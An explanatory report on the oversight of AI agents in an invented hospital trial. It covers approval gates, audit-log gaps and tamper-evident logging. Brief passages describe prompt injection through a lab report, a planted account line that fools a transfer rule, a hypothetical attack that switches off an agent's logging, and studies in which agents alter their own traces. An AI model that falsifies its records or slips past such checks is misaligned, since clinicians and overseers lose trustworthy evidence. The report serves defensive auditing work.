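A delegation token grants permission in advance, so it cannot replace the gate. A token that lets the ordering agent change patient 4417's dose until 6 p.m. covers 600 mg as well as 60 mg, unless Dr Mensah sets a limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are hard to write. Formal permission languages work well for listing the databases an agent may use but less well for open-ended tasks, and ordinary language is too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal rules for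 the user to review, but users may miss translation errors. They leave evaluating these translations to future work.

Payment systems offer a closer model for the gate. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed authorisations cryptographically tied to the contents of a transaction. *Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent's authority against an organisation's current records each time the agent tries to act, then issuing a single-use credential. The hospital's gate could issue one for 60 mg for patient 4417, and the pharmacy system could reject it for any other dose. The approval and the change would then share a credential, so the hospital would not need the reference number to match them.

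### Work on common standards

The hospital could build this itself, but agents from several suppliers need a common format. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide building blocks such as the "act" field, but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

Prasad and colleagues propose an identifier that the system creates at the start of a task and keeps through every token exchange. If suppliers implemented it reliably, it could serve the same purpose as the hospital's reference number. Their proposal has "declared" versions, in which the authorization server vouches for the chain of actors, and "verified" versions, in which each actor also signs proof of its step. With a verified version, the hospital would have evidence of the planning agent's involvement that did not depend on the server alone. Both proposals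 are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Such drafts expire within six months, and other documents can replace them at any time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage, with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST proposes a demonstration with commercially available technology that would lead to a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a talk planned for November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback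 on a rolling basis. For now, a hospital buying agents would have to write its own identity requirements into its contracts.

### What a valid token leaves unproved

Suppose the hospital adopts all of this and every signature in the chain is valid, but the patient still receives a dose based on someone else's kidney result. The signatures show only that Dr Mensah gave the ordering agent authority, that someone or something used the agent's key, and that the call stayed within its limits.

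The tokens contain nothing about the laboratory report, so they would be the same if the report had been correct and the planning agent had misread it, or if an attacker had hidden an instruction in it. Genuine credentials also hid the attack on the procurement agent. The Australian Signals Directorate calls such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted agent that someone misuses to take unauthorised actions. Prasad and colleagues state that their draft does not cover the safety of the content that agents pass along.

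To investigate the cause, the hospital also needs a record of what each agent read. The Infosecurity Magazine article recommends recording where important inputs came from, when the agent retrieved them, which agent used them, and whether they influenced a decision. Software can log the first three, but influence is harder to establish. Even if a log shows that the laboratory report was in the planning agent's input when it proposed 60 mg, the agent might have proposed the same dose without the report.

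## How agent logs are lost or altered, and what tamper-evident logging proves

A hospital can require its agents to record every approver, credential and laboratory report and still be unable to find the record of a particular dose change. The software may never have recorded the event, or may have left out a field the hospital needs, such as the approver. The record may have expired, or someone may have deleted it. It may also be false because someone changed it or made it up. Tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes to stored records detectable, helps with only some of these failures.

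### Events that left no record

Organisations use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents, and its documentation lists the administrative actions that it logs by default. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Datadog carried out several of these actions on a test agent and searched the log 24 hours later. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that four kinds of action had left no event: changing how users sign in to an agent, sharing it, publishing it, and changing the settings for its conversation logs. In a hypothetical attack that Datadog describes, someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off the conversation log, published the agent and extracted its data as an anonymous user, all without an audit record.

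Microsoft fixed the logging by early October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem, and the two events were still not appearing reliably when Datadog published its report in March 2026. A hospital that tests its logs once, before a trial, can't assume they still work a month later.

Those were actions by people who administer agents, but traces of an agent's own work can have gaps too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five coding agents in an isolated test environment that kept its own record of what passed between the scaffolding and the model. One agent, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the scaffolding rejected the reply and asked for one call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, rejections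 for this or one other reason left gaps in the traces of 19 of 28 runs.

The traces omitted only attempts, because the scaffolding never ran the refused calls. An investigator might still need to see those attempts. If the hospital's ordering agent requested 600 mg, was refused and then requested 60 mg, a trace with this fault would show only an ordinary order for 60 mg. In the experiment, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent wrote nearly all of those. A reader could not tell a faulty record from a sound one by examining the record alone.

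### Records that lack a needed field

Zack Korman found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit logging on 4 July 2025 while trying to trigger the audit log for software he was developing. The flaw became public that August. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had accessed it. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log did not show the access. The log entry was probably missing a field, although some accounts describe a missing record. Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, points out that a malicious employee could have used the flaw to read files undetected, but that it could also happen by chance.

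Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the flaw at a security conference in August 2024. Some organisations may therefore have had incomplete logs for about a year without knowing it.

Sources differ on what was missing from the Copilot audit log. Pistachio calls the log "empty", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* refers to file access without audit log entries. heise online describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the event was recorded without the file's name. The last account is the most specific, and it fits the log's format, in which Microsoft defines a field for every file, document or email that Copilot accessed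 to answer a request. Without an event, an investigator could not have known from the log that the employee had used Copilot. An event without a file name would at least show who used it and when. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot not to link to a file, and the resulting record listed the files.

Other fields are missing by design. Microsoft's audit log holds only metadata about Copilot, not the text of prompts, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a similarly sparse log, which records only that an action occurred, when, and whether it was permitted. Such a log can't show whether a person was able to intervene, because that depends on who had the authority to do so and how long they had. To distinguish a four-minute review from a two-second click, the hospital's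 gate would need to record when it presented a dose as well as when the clinician approved it.

### Records that expire or disappear

Organisations rarely keep detailed logs forever, because storage costs money and the logs often contain personal data. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who handles incidents for the security company LevelBlue, says that new log entries start replacing old ones as soon as an incident occurs. Her interview is about employees who use AI tools without approval, where the firewall's records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. Some clients have taken three days to report that they could not find the requested logs or had never stored them. This is only one practitioner's experience, but it gives a hospital good reason to check its retention settings before it needs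 the logs.

If the hospital's trial runs for 60 days with 50 dose changes a day, and the planning agent's supplier deletes traces after 30 days, half of the 3,000 traces will be gone by the end. The pharmacy system may keep its own log for seven years, but that log can't restore the planning agent's input. The shortest retention period in the chain therefore limits how far back an investigator can reconstruct a complete run. The hospital could negotiate a longer period or copy the fields it needs into its own storage every day.

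Deletion can also be deliberate. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The paper notes that operating systems have long offered better protection, including files where programs can add lines but can't change existing ones.

### Records that someone changed or made up

A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and others found that agents were able to alter their own traces. A person with access to the storage could do the same, and so could faulty or compromised scaffolding.

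An investigator who reads an altered trace may not notice the alteration. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented a single item in each copy. Language models and human annotators then judged the originals and the copies separately. One model identified 49 percent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Another identified 85 percent of the altered copies but also flagged 42 percent of the originals. The human annotators, by majority vote, identified 37 percent of the altered copies and flagged 10 percent of the originals.

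The experiment was deliberately hard. It used alterations that had been repaired until a strong model could not pick them out even with the original alongside, so readers might do better against clumsy tampering. Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on someone noticing that an approval looks forged, and needs a check that software can run.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. With a good function, changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain uses this property to tie each log entry to everything before it:

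h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash stored with that entry. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). The table shows three entries from the invented hospital, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| i | Entry e(i) | How the software computes h(i) | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordering agent requests 60 mg for patient 4417 | H(h(0), e(1)) | 7c1e |
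| 2 | Dr Lind approves 60 mg | H(7c1e, e(2)) | b04a |
| 3 | Gate releases the call | H(b04a, e(3)) | 52f9 |

To check the log, an auditor recomputes each hash from the start and compares it with the stored one. If someone has changed entry 2 to 600 mg, its recomputed hash will no longer be b04a. If someone has removed entry 2, the auditor will combine 7c1e with the gate's entry and get something other than 52f9, because the software used b04a to compute 52f9.

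If someone cuts off entry 3, by contrast, the two remaining entries still match their hashes, so the result looks like a valid, shorter log. The auditor can detect the cut only if they know from another source that the chain should end in 52f9.

A careful attacker could also change entry 2 and then recompute both later hashes. Anyone can run the hash function, so the new chain would be consistent. A copy of 52f9 that the attacker cannot reach would expose this as well.

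Now suppose that Dr Lind first refused a dose of 600 mg, and the gate's software does not record refusals. The log contains the same three entries and every hash matches. The missing refusal leaves no sign because none of the hashes were computed from it.

In tests, hash chains have revealed changes within a log but missed deletions from its end. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain whose hashes require a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot recompute them. It reports five kinds of tampering, each repeated 100 times on ten-entry logs. These included changing the middle entry and removing it, and the check caught all 500 attempts. None of the five involved deleting entries from the end. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested such deletions, and its check missed them because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

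Several designs deposit the latest hash outside the organisation that keeps the log. *Mandato* (2026) uses qualified timestamps, which come from regulated providers, but it offers only a plan for evaluating the system. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Either kind of deposit protects only the entries that precede it. If the hospital deposited a hash every hour, someone could still delete up to an hour of the newest entries before the next deposit.

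### Signatures and separate custody

The writer of a log can also sign entries with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signatures but can't forge them. In a hash chain that uses a secret key, an auditor who can check the hashes can also produce false ones. This is one reason Nian and colleagues rank signatures highest on their scale of protection, followed by hash chains, append-only storage and no protection.

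Few agents seem to have reached the upper levels. Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the 71 works they reviewed for *From Agent Traces to Trust*, though they selected those works by following citations and don't claim to have covered the whole field.

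Signing offers little protection if the ordering agent's scaffolding holds the key, because an attacker who takes over the scaffolding can sign false entries. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that keeps signed logs of agents' decisions, and acknowledges that whoever holds its signing key could write a consistent false history. For most hospitals, who holds the keys and controls the storage will matter more than the signature method.

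*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two long-standing entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls. AU-9 protects audit information against unauthorised modification and deletion, and AC-5 separates duties among people. At the hospital, the gate could send its entries to storage run by the information security team. The gate would have permission to add entries but not to change or delete them, and the team that maintains the gate would have no administrator rights over the storage. Hiding an approval after the fact would then require both teams to cooperate.

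Separate software can also do the recording. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing such software, called "witnesses", at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegations. Each witness keeps its signing key in protected hardware and numbers the entries on each channel. If entry 43 follows entry 41, an auditor knows that an entry is missing, though not what it contained. This works only on channels with a witness. A dose change sent through an unmonitored channel would get no number, so its absence from the log would leave no gap.

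### Records written before the action

Software often records an action while performing it or afterward. If the hospital's gate crashed between releasing a dose change and saving the record, the patient's dose would change but the gate's log would not show it.

Arslan's system, Janus, logs an agent's action before it happens rather than after. When an agent proposes an action, Janus saves the proposal. If a validating program or a person must respond to it, Janus saves the response too. It then applies a fixed rule, using only what the log contains, to decide whether the action may proceed, and saves the decision. Janus releases the call to the outside system only once these entries are in storage that would survive a crash. An auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can later recompute each decision.

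A crash can now leave a record of an action that was never carried out, but it can't leave a completed action unrecorded. This is safer for the hospital because a pharmacist who finds an approved change with no result knows to check the patient's current dose, whereas nobody would know to check after an unrecorded change. Janus may also send the same call twice after a crash, so it attaches an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise the repeat. Setting a dose to 60 mg twice is harmless, but applying "increase by 20 mg" twice would raise the dose by 40 mg.

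The guarantee depends on Janus controlling the call. Arslan describes one mode in which Janus itself holds the call, and another in which it relies on the agent's program to wait. In the second mode, a program that ignored a refusal could still act. The order of events also doesn't make the recorded contents correct. If a model misreads a loan request for 40,000 as one for 4,000, Janus records and judges the smaller amount.

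Arslan also found a serious fault in an earlier version of Janus that had passed its own audit. It attached each approval to an attempt rather than to the exact proposal, so a person's approval of 100 could count towards a payment of 1,000,000. The hospital's hazard log lists the same fault as a possible cause, where a gate accepts an approval given for a different dose.

The available measurements suggest that checking and signing need not slow agents down much. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, on a single laptop. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a system that intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies policies and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 14.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Those times include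 extracting the text of the call, a network round trip, classifying the call and evaluating the policies. By comparison, a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

The AEGIS figures do not show how much delay comes from recording an action before taking it. Arslan's comparison of related systems puts AEGIS among those that do not hold an action until its record is safely stored. The figures also exclude the time a person takes to approve an action, which was about four minutes for patient 4417.

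False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 36 legitimate dose changes over the hospital's trial. However, the test calls were things like database queries and file reads, so the hospital would have to measure its own rate.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

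A log has integrity if nobody has changed its records since the software wrote them. It is complete if every relevant event has a record, and true if the records match what happened. A signed hash chain whose latest hash is held elsewhere is good evidence of integrity, but it doesn't establish that the log is complete or true.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and then made its scaffolding write false records. In 14 runs the scaffolding omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because the software had computed the hashes from the false entries.

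Tamper-evident records alone cannot prove that a log is complete. Zhao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with valid permission, and logs them. In the other, it sends the same two emails and a third without permission, but omits the third from its log. The log, its signatures, its hashes and any copies of the hashes held elsewhere are identical in both cases. A check that reads only these records must therefore return the same verdict for both histories. It cannot safely report that every email had permission, because that would be wrong in the second. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

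Signed logs, which OWASP recommends for T8, are not enough because a signature neither adds missing records nor explains an agent's decisions. The table shows what the signed chain does and what else the hospital would need.

| Failure | Effect of a signed hash chain with its latest hash held elsewhere | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recorded the event | None | A record of the same event from another component |
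| The record lacks a field | None; the signature covers the incomplete record | A gate that refuses to release a call until every required field is present |
| The record expired or someone deleted it | Can reveal the loss but cannot restore the record | A long enough retention period and a copy in separate custody |
| Someone changed the record later | Reveals the change | A copy in separate custody, to recover the original |
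| The record was false from the start | None | A comparison with another component's record |

Signing is still worthwhile, particularly when a clinician and a supplier disagree and each suspects the other of editing the log. The component that handled the call, such as the gate, should write and sign the entry. If a language model writes the entry, a signature only preserves the model's own description of what it did.

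OWASP also recommends comprehensive logging, which addresses T8. But Zhao and colleagues show that a hospital can't confirm a log is comprehensive by examining that log alone.

### Comparing counts with the pharmacy's log

Financial auditors have the same difficulty with a company's books. Zhao and colleagues borrow two tests from an international auditing standard, ISA 315: whether the recorded events happened, and whether every event was recorded. Applying these tests to an agent means comparing its log, in both directions, with a record that the agent does not write. They give a worked example in which a company's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four.

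This method has performed much better in experiments than careful reading. Dai and colleagues compared agents' records with the ledger kept by their test environment, using rules fixed in advance. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On a separate set of records in five formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations.

The hospital already has a second record, because the pharmacy system logs every dose it changes. Suppose the gate's log shows 2,990 released calls during the trial, while the pharmacy system's log shows 3,000 dose changes made with the ordering agent's credential. At least ten changes then have no entry in the gate's log, even if every signature in that log verifies.

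The totals may not show everything. When the hospital matches individual entries by approval number, patient and dose, it finds the following.

| Result of matching | Entries |
|---|---|
| In both logs | 2,986 |
| Only in the pharmacy system's log | 14 |
| Only in the gate's log | 4 |

Fourteen changes are missing from the gate's log, although the totals differ by only ten, because the log also includes four calls that the gate released but the pharmacy system did not carry out, perhaps because it returned an error. If fourteen calls had failed this way, both totals would have been 3,000, and comparing them would not have revealed the missing changes. Comparing totals is a useful daily check because it takes little effort, but evidence about individual doses requires matching each change to a logged call.

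The comparison also depends on how independent the two logs are. If the pharmacy system copied its entries from the gate's log, or one administrator could edit both, the same omission could appear in each. A shared credential can also make it unclear who acted. In the mail gateway example, the agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped its entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The pharmacy system's log covers only changes that reached it, so it cannot reveal that a refusal is missing from the gate's log.

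The gate may have handled the calls behind the hospital's fourteen unmatched changes but failed to record them, or the calls may have bypassed the gate. The pharmacy system's log could show which happened only if it recorded which component delivered each call.

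## Why missing records prevent a hazard from being closed

After the trial, the hospital's safety team wants to close the hazard log entry for dose changes that no clinician approved. Nobody noticed an unapproved change among the 3,000 dose changes, but 176 of them could not be checked because the reference number linking each change to its approval was lost during a handoff. Whether the team can still close the entry depends on the closure criteria and on how many of the 176 could have been unapproved.

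### What closure demands

In SMP11, the team closes a hazard after evaluating the risk, agreeing the mitigations and giving each one an owner. According to ASEMS, the team then records a formal closure that refers to the evidence and justifies calling the risk ALARP. Reports from the log must also separate controls already in place from those still being considered or planned. ASEMS advises treating the ALARP argument as provisional until every mitigation has been confirmed.

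The American counterpart is MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012). Under this standard, according to AcqNotes' *Element 6 Verify, Validate, and Document Risk Reduction*, a program manager must verify that the team has implemented each mitigation and separately validate that it is effective. An engineer can verify that the approval gate exists by looking at it, but showing that it stops unapproved changes takes more work.

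The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A named person therefore decides whether to accept a risk, and may accept one that nobody has measured well. However, the evidence still has to go on file. A briefing from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) lists verification of risk reductions among the minimum contents of the standard's hazard tracking system.

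Taken together, the British and American procedures make roughly five demands. Missing records affect some of them much more than others.

| Demand | Evidence at the hospital | Effect of missing trial records |
|---|---|---|
| The team has specified the mitigation | The gate's design and the exact rule it enforces | None |
| The mitigation is in place | Inspection of the installed gate and the pharmacy system's settings | Usually none |
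| The mitigation works | Trial records that link each dose change to an approval | The team cannot confirm the unlinked changes |
| Someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk | A signed decision, based on an estimate of how often the gate fails | The estimate rests on an assumption about the unlinked changes |
| The entry stays in the log | The entry and the evidence it cites | The closure loses its support if the cited records expire |

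SMP11 also creates a difficulty before the trial starts, because equipment should not be used where it may present a hazard, even in a trial, until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. The hospital needs the trial to produce its evidence, but the trial changes real patients' doses. The hospital could use a temporary control that does not depend on the gate, such as having a pharmacist check that each new dose is safe for the patient before a nurse gives it. MIL-STD-882E calls this kind of risk "event risk", meaning the risk from a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test. Another briefing, NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), treats a test or demonstration as a separate risk acceptance scenario.

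### Five conditions for a verdict on an agent's action

Neither procedure was written with agents in mind, and neither specifies what a record of an agent's action must contain to count as evidence. Nian and colleagues derive these requirements from the verdict an auditor must reach. A defensible verdict identifies the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

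| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the hospital's records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a call to the pharmacy system but not the dose |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that another clinician had refused the same dose |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | No record identifies the approver |
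| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the ordering agent but not the planning agent or Dr Mensah |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The team that maintains the gate can edit its log |

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. Integrity supports the others, since a complete record is of little use if someone may have rewritten it. Nian and colleagues argue informally that the list is complete but do not prove it, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system using all five.

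The paper also proposes ways to score each dimension. For action recoverability, for example, one score measures how many relevant actions appear in the record, and another measures how many of the necessary fields are preserved. A log that mentions every dose change but omits the doses would score high on the first and low on the second. A run counts as auditable when its scores pass thresholds that each organisation sets, but the paper offers no guidance on where to set them.

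Such thresholds could mislead a safety team deciding whether to close a hazard. Suppose the hospital has ten rules for its agents and its records are good enough to check nine of them. It scores 90 percent on policy checkability, which sounds good, but the rule it can't check may be the one about approvals. The team should look at whether it can check the rule that its mitigation enforces, and ignore the average.

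### The undecidable verdict

The three verdicts of comply, violate and undecidable apply only to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a machine can check from recorded fields. One example is "A clinician must approve this dose before the pharmacy system changes it." Their framework does not cover a policy such as "The clinician must consider the dose carefully", because a machine cannot check it from recorded fields.

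Nian and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that a rule is undecidable when a field it needs is missing from the records of every relevant step. The proof takes a few lines. A decision requires each needed field to appear somewhere in those records. They concede that this is not a deep result.

If none of the hospital's logs had a field for approvals, all 3,000 changes would be undecidable. Adding the field later would help only with new changes, because no analysis can recover information that nobody recorded and that left no other trace. Signing the old logs would not help either, since a signature cannot show that nobody altered the records before it was added. The hospital would have to run the trial again.

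The actual trial is less bad because the gate did record its approvals. Applying the rule to each change separately gives 2,824 verdicts of "comply" and 176 of "undecidable".

The safety team also needs a verdict on the trial as a whole. A single proven violation would show that the gate does not always work, no matter how many other records were missing. To confirm the mitigation, however, the team must show that every change had an approval, which requires the records for all 3,000 changes. If any are missing, finding no violation in the rest is not enough.

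### Whether existing agent traces record approvals

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that when researchers replayed existing agent traces through a rule checker, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The original study supports a narrower conclusion than the one this summary suggests on its own, which is that developers routinely forget to log approvals.

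*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for explicit approvals in recorded runs from three collections that researchers use to test the safety of agents. It found none in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, six in 483 attack sequences from STAC, and two in 571 records from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of events but had no real timestamps.

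AgentDojo contains no approvals because the user never has a turn in which to give one. Each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start. STAC does have later user turns. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages instead of the tool names, they found permission in 39 of the 483 sequences, but it came before the harmful step in only three.

They then ran the same search on τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail tasks whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5 percent), the user gave permission before the change. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the shortage is specific to attack collections and does not apply to agent traces in general. All four collections were made for research, so they are weak evidence of how often working hospitals or banks record approvals. For the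 hospital, adding an approval field achieves nothing unless the workflow also has a step where a clinician can approve or refuse.

Without an "undecidable" verdict, the study's rules flagged every risky action that had no approval earlier in the trace. AgentDojo has no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, including actions in 79.2 percent of the harmless banking runs. A hospital using the same kind of checker would report 176 violations. Those cases would be reasonable to review, but the records would no more support a finding of 176 violations than a finding of none.

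Missing timestamps cause a similar problem for any rule with a time limit. In an illustrative example by Kekatos and colleagues, consent lasts for 24 hours, so an export 12 hours after consent is allowed, but one after 48 hours is a violation. If the hospital's approvals lapse after an hour, in case a new laboratory result arrives, a log that records only the order of events cannot show whether an approval was still valid.

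### How many violations the gaps could contain

How bad could the 176 unlinked changes be? The answer depends almost entirely on why the reference numbers disappeared.

Start with the assumption that the software lost them at random. The hospital can then treat the other 2,824 changes as a fair sample of the whole. If the gate let through a fraction p of changes without approval, the probability of finding no violation in the sample would be

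(1 − p)^2,824

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. It is about 3/2,824, or 0.11 percent. With all 3,000 records the bound would have been 3/3,000, or 0.10 percent, so random loss on this scale barely raises the hospital's bound.

If we assume instead that every unlinked change was a violation, the rate in the trial was 176/3,000, or 5.9 percent. That is a share of the changes in this trial, while the earlier 0.11 percent is a limit on the gate's long-run failure rate, but together they give an idea of the range. At the trial's pace of 50 changes a day, 0.11 percent would mean about 19 unapproved doses a year, and 5.9 percent would mean about 1,070.

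Even a few violations within the gap would matter. If the hospital tolerates one unapproved change in 1,000, three violations among the 176 would be enough to reach that limit.

The lower figure holds only if an unapproved change was as likely to keep its reference number as an approved one, and if the hospital would then have noticed that the approval was missing. The team has to sort the changes by whether the number survived, and only then look for approvals. If it instead defined a "linked" change as one with a matching approval, no unapproved change could qualify. The linked changes would then contain no violations however badly the gate worked, and the calculation would be worthless.

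Even with the right definition, the assumption may fail without any bad intent. The gate is one of the components that pass the number on, so a call that bypassed the gate could well arrive without its number. The same fault would then cause both the violation and the missing record.

Deliberate concealment invalidates the assumption. Suppose the gate failed 100 times, someone removed the reference numbers from exactly those 100 changes, and the software lost another 76 numbers by chance. The hospital would see 2,824 changes with approvals and 176 without numbers. It would see the same if the gate had never failed and the software had lost all 176 numbers by chance, so the team could not tell the two cases apart from the data. A longer trial would not help. With ten times as many changes, the calculated bound would shrink to about 0.01 percent but would be just as unfounded. A hash chain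 might reveal that someone had deleted stored numbers, but not that the software had never written them.

The hospital can partly make up for the missing records by investigating a random sample of the gaps. Suppose it picks 60 of the 176 changes at random and uses other evidence, such as notes that clinicians made in the patients' files at the time, to establish whether each was approved. If all 60 were, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that no more than seven of the 176 lacked approval, which is 0.23 percent of the trial. This works whatever caused the loss, because the hospital itself chooses the sample at random. But the other evidence has to give a definite answer in every case, and whoever removed the numbers must not have been able to forge it.

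### Closing the hazard on design evidence

The hospital might be able to close the hazard without the trial records. If engineers can prove that the pharmacy system never changes a dose without going through the gate, and that the gate never releases a dose without an approval for it, then all 176 changes must have had approvals. MIL-STD-882E allows this kind of proof in principle, since it accepts analysis and inspection as well as testing and demonstration. The lost numbers would still make a future investigation harder.

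Such a proof would fail for the gate in the trial because the gate forwards calls with the ordering agent's own credential. The pharmacy system accepts that credential, so the agent could make the call directly unless the network blocks every other route. The single-use credential for an approved dose would close that route if only the gate could issue one and the pharmacy system accepted no other credential. Engineers could then read the gate's code, check which accounts and routes exist, and try to change a dose without the credential.

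Design evidence is strongest when, as here, the claim concerns a small piece of ordinary software and holds regardless of what text the model produces. It is weak when the mitigation is an instruction to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the software. They cite another in which programs that condense an agent's working context kept, on average, only 17 percent of the user's constraints. A prompt instruction such as "Always ask a clinician first" might therefore be missing from the model's context by the time it orders a dose.

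A software control can also rest on the wrong evidence. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allowed a bank transfer only if the payee had already appeared in the trace as a party to an earlier transaction. They then planted a single line, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker, and the rule accepted 94 percent of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. A stricter version accepted a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made, and the planted lines had no effect on it. Without planted lines, the two versions gave identical results, so the hospital could not have learned from an ordinary trial which version it had. Its engineers should make sure that the gate takes approvals from the clinician's own session and not from text in an agent's trace, and they should test it by trying to plant an approval.

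Such tests also need trustworthy records, though on a much smaller scale. The evidence that the pharmacy system rejected 200 forged calls is itself a log. Agents can alter their own traces, so a component outside their control should record the tests.

Every proof also has assumptions. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify, a property that engineers can check by inspection. But they assume that nobody has compromised the scaffolding and that no operator can rewrite the store, and they list unlogged side channels as an open problem. A hospital would have to make similar assumptions, such as that nobody creates an emergency account with direct access to the pharmacy system. An inspection in March can't show that no such account exists in June, so the hospital also needs some monitoring while the system is in use, such as a daily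 comparison of the gate's log with the pharmacy system's.

A proof about the gate can establish that someone signed in as Dr Lind approved 60 mg, but not that she read the dose. If clinicians typically approve within two seconds, the gate may work perfectly but protect hardly anyone, and only records from real use would show this.

Design evidence can close the part of the hazard that concerns bypassing the gate, provided the hospital installed the system its engineers analysed and watches for changes. The part that depends on how people use the gate still needs runtime evidence.

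### What the safety team can do

With 176 undecidable changes and a gate that an agent could bypass, the team has four main options. It should not drop the 176 changes and report that the gate worked in all 2,824 remaining cases.

| Option | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hazard open | Better evidence is on its way | The hospital normally cannot put the system into service |
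| Accept the risk provisionally | Another control protects patients, and the team can limit how large the gap is | The temporary arrangement may become permanent |
| Restrict the agent | The agent remains useful without the dangerous action | Clinicians lose some of the benefit |
| Replace the mitigation | The hospital can verify a different control | The new control needs its own evidence and may create new hazards |

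The hazard stays open by default, and the status "awaiting confirmation of mitigation actions" describes its state accurately. Keeping it open can delay the equipment's entry into service, because SMP11 does not normally allow a team to declare equipment operational while its risks lack a formal ALARP declaration.

That creates pressure for some form of provisional closure. SMP11 has no such status, apart from its exception for military teams. The event risk in MIL-STD-882E is a better model, since it ties an acceptance to one configuration and one occasion. The hospital might accept the risk for 90 days, for the current versions of the gate and both models, provided a pharmacist checks every new dose. The acceptance would lapse if more than five unlinked changes occurred in a week. Without an expiry date, nobody has a reason to look at the entry again. The people exposed to the risk should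 also have a say. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. At the hospital that would mean at least the clinicians, and arguably the patients.

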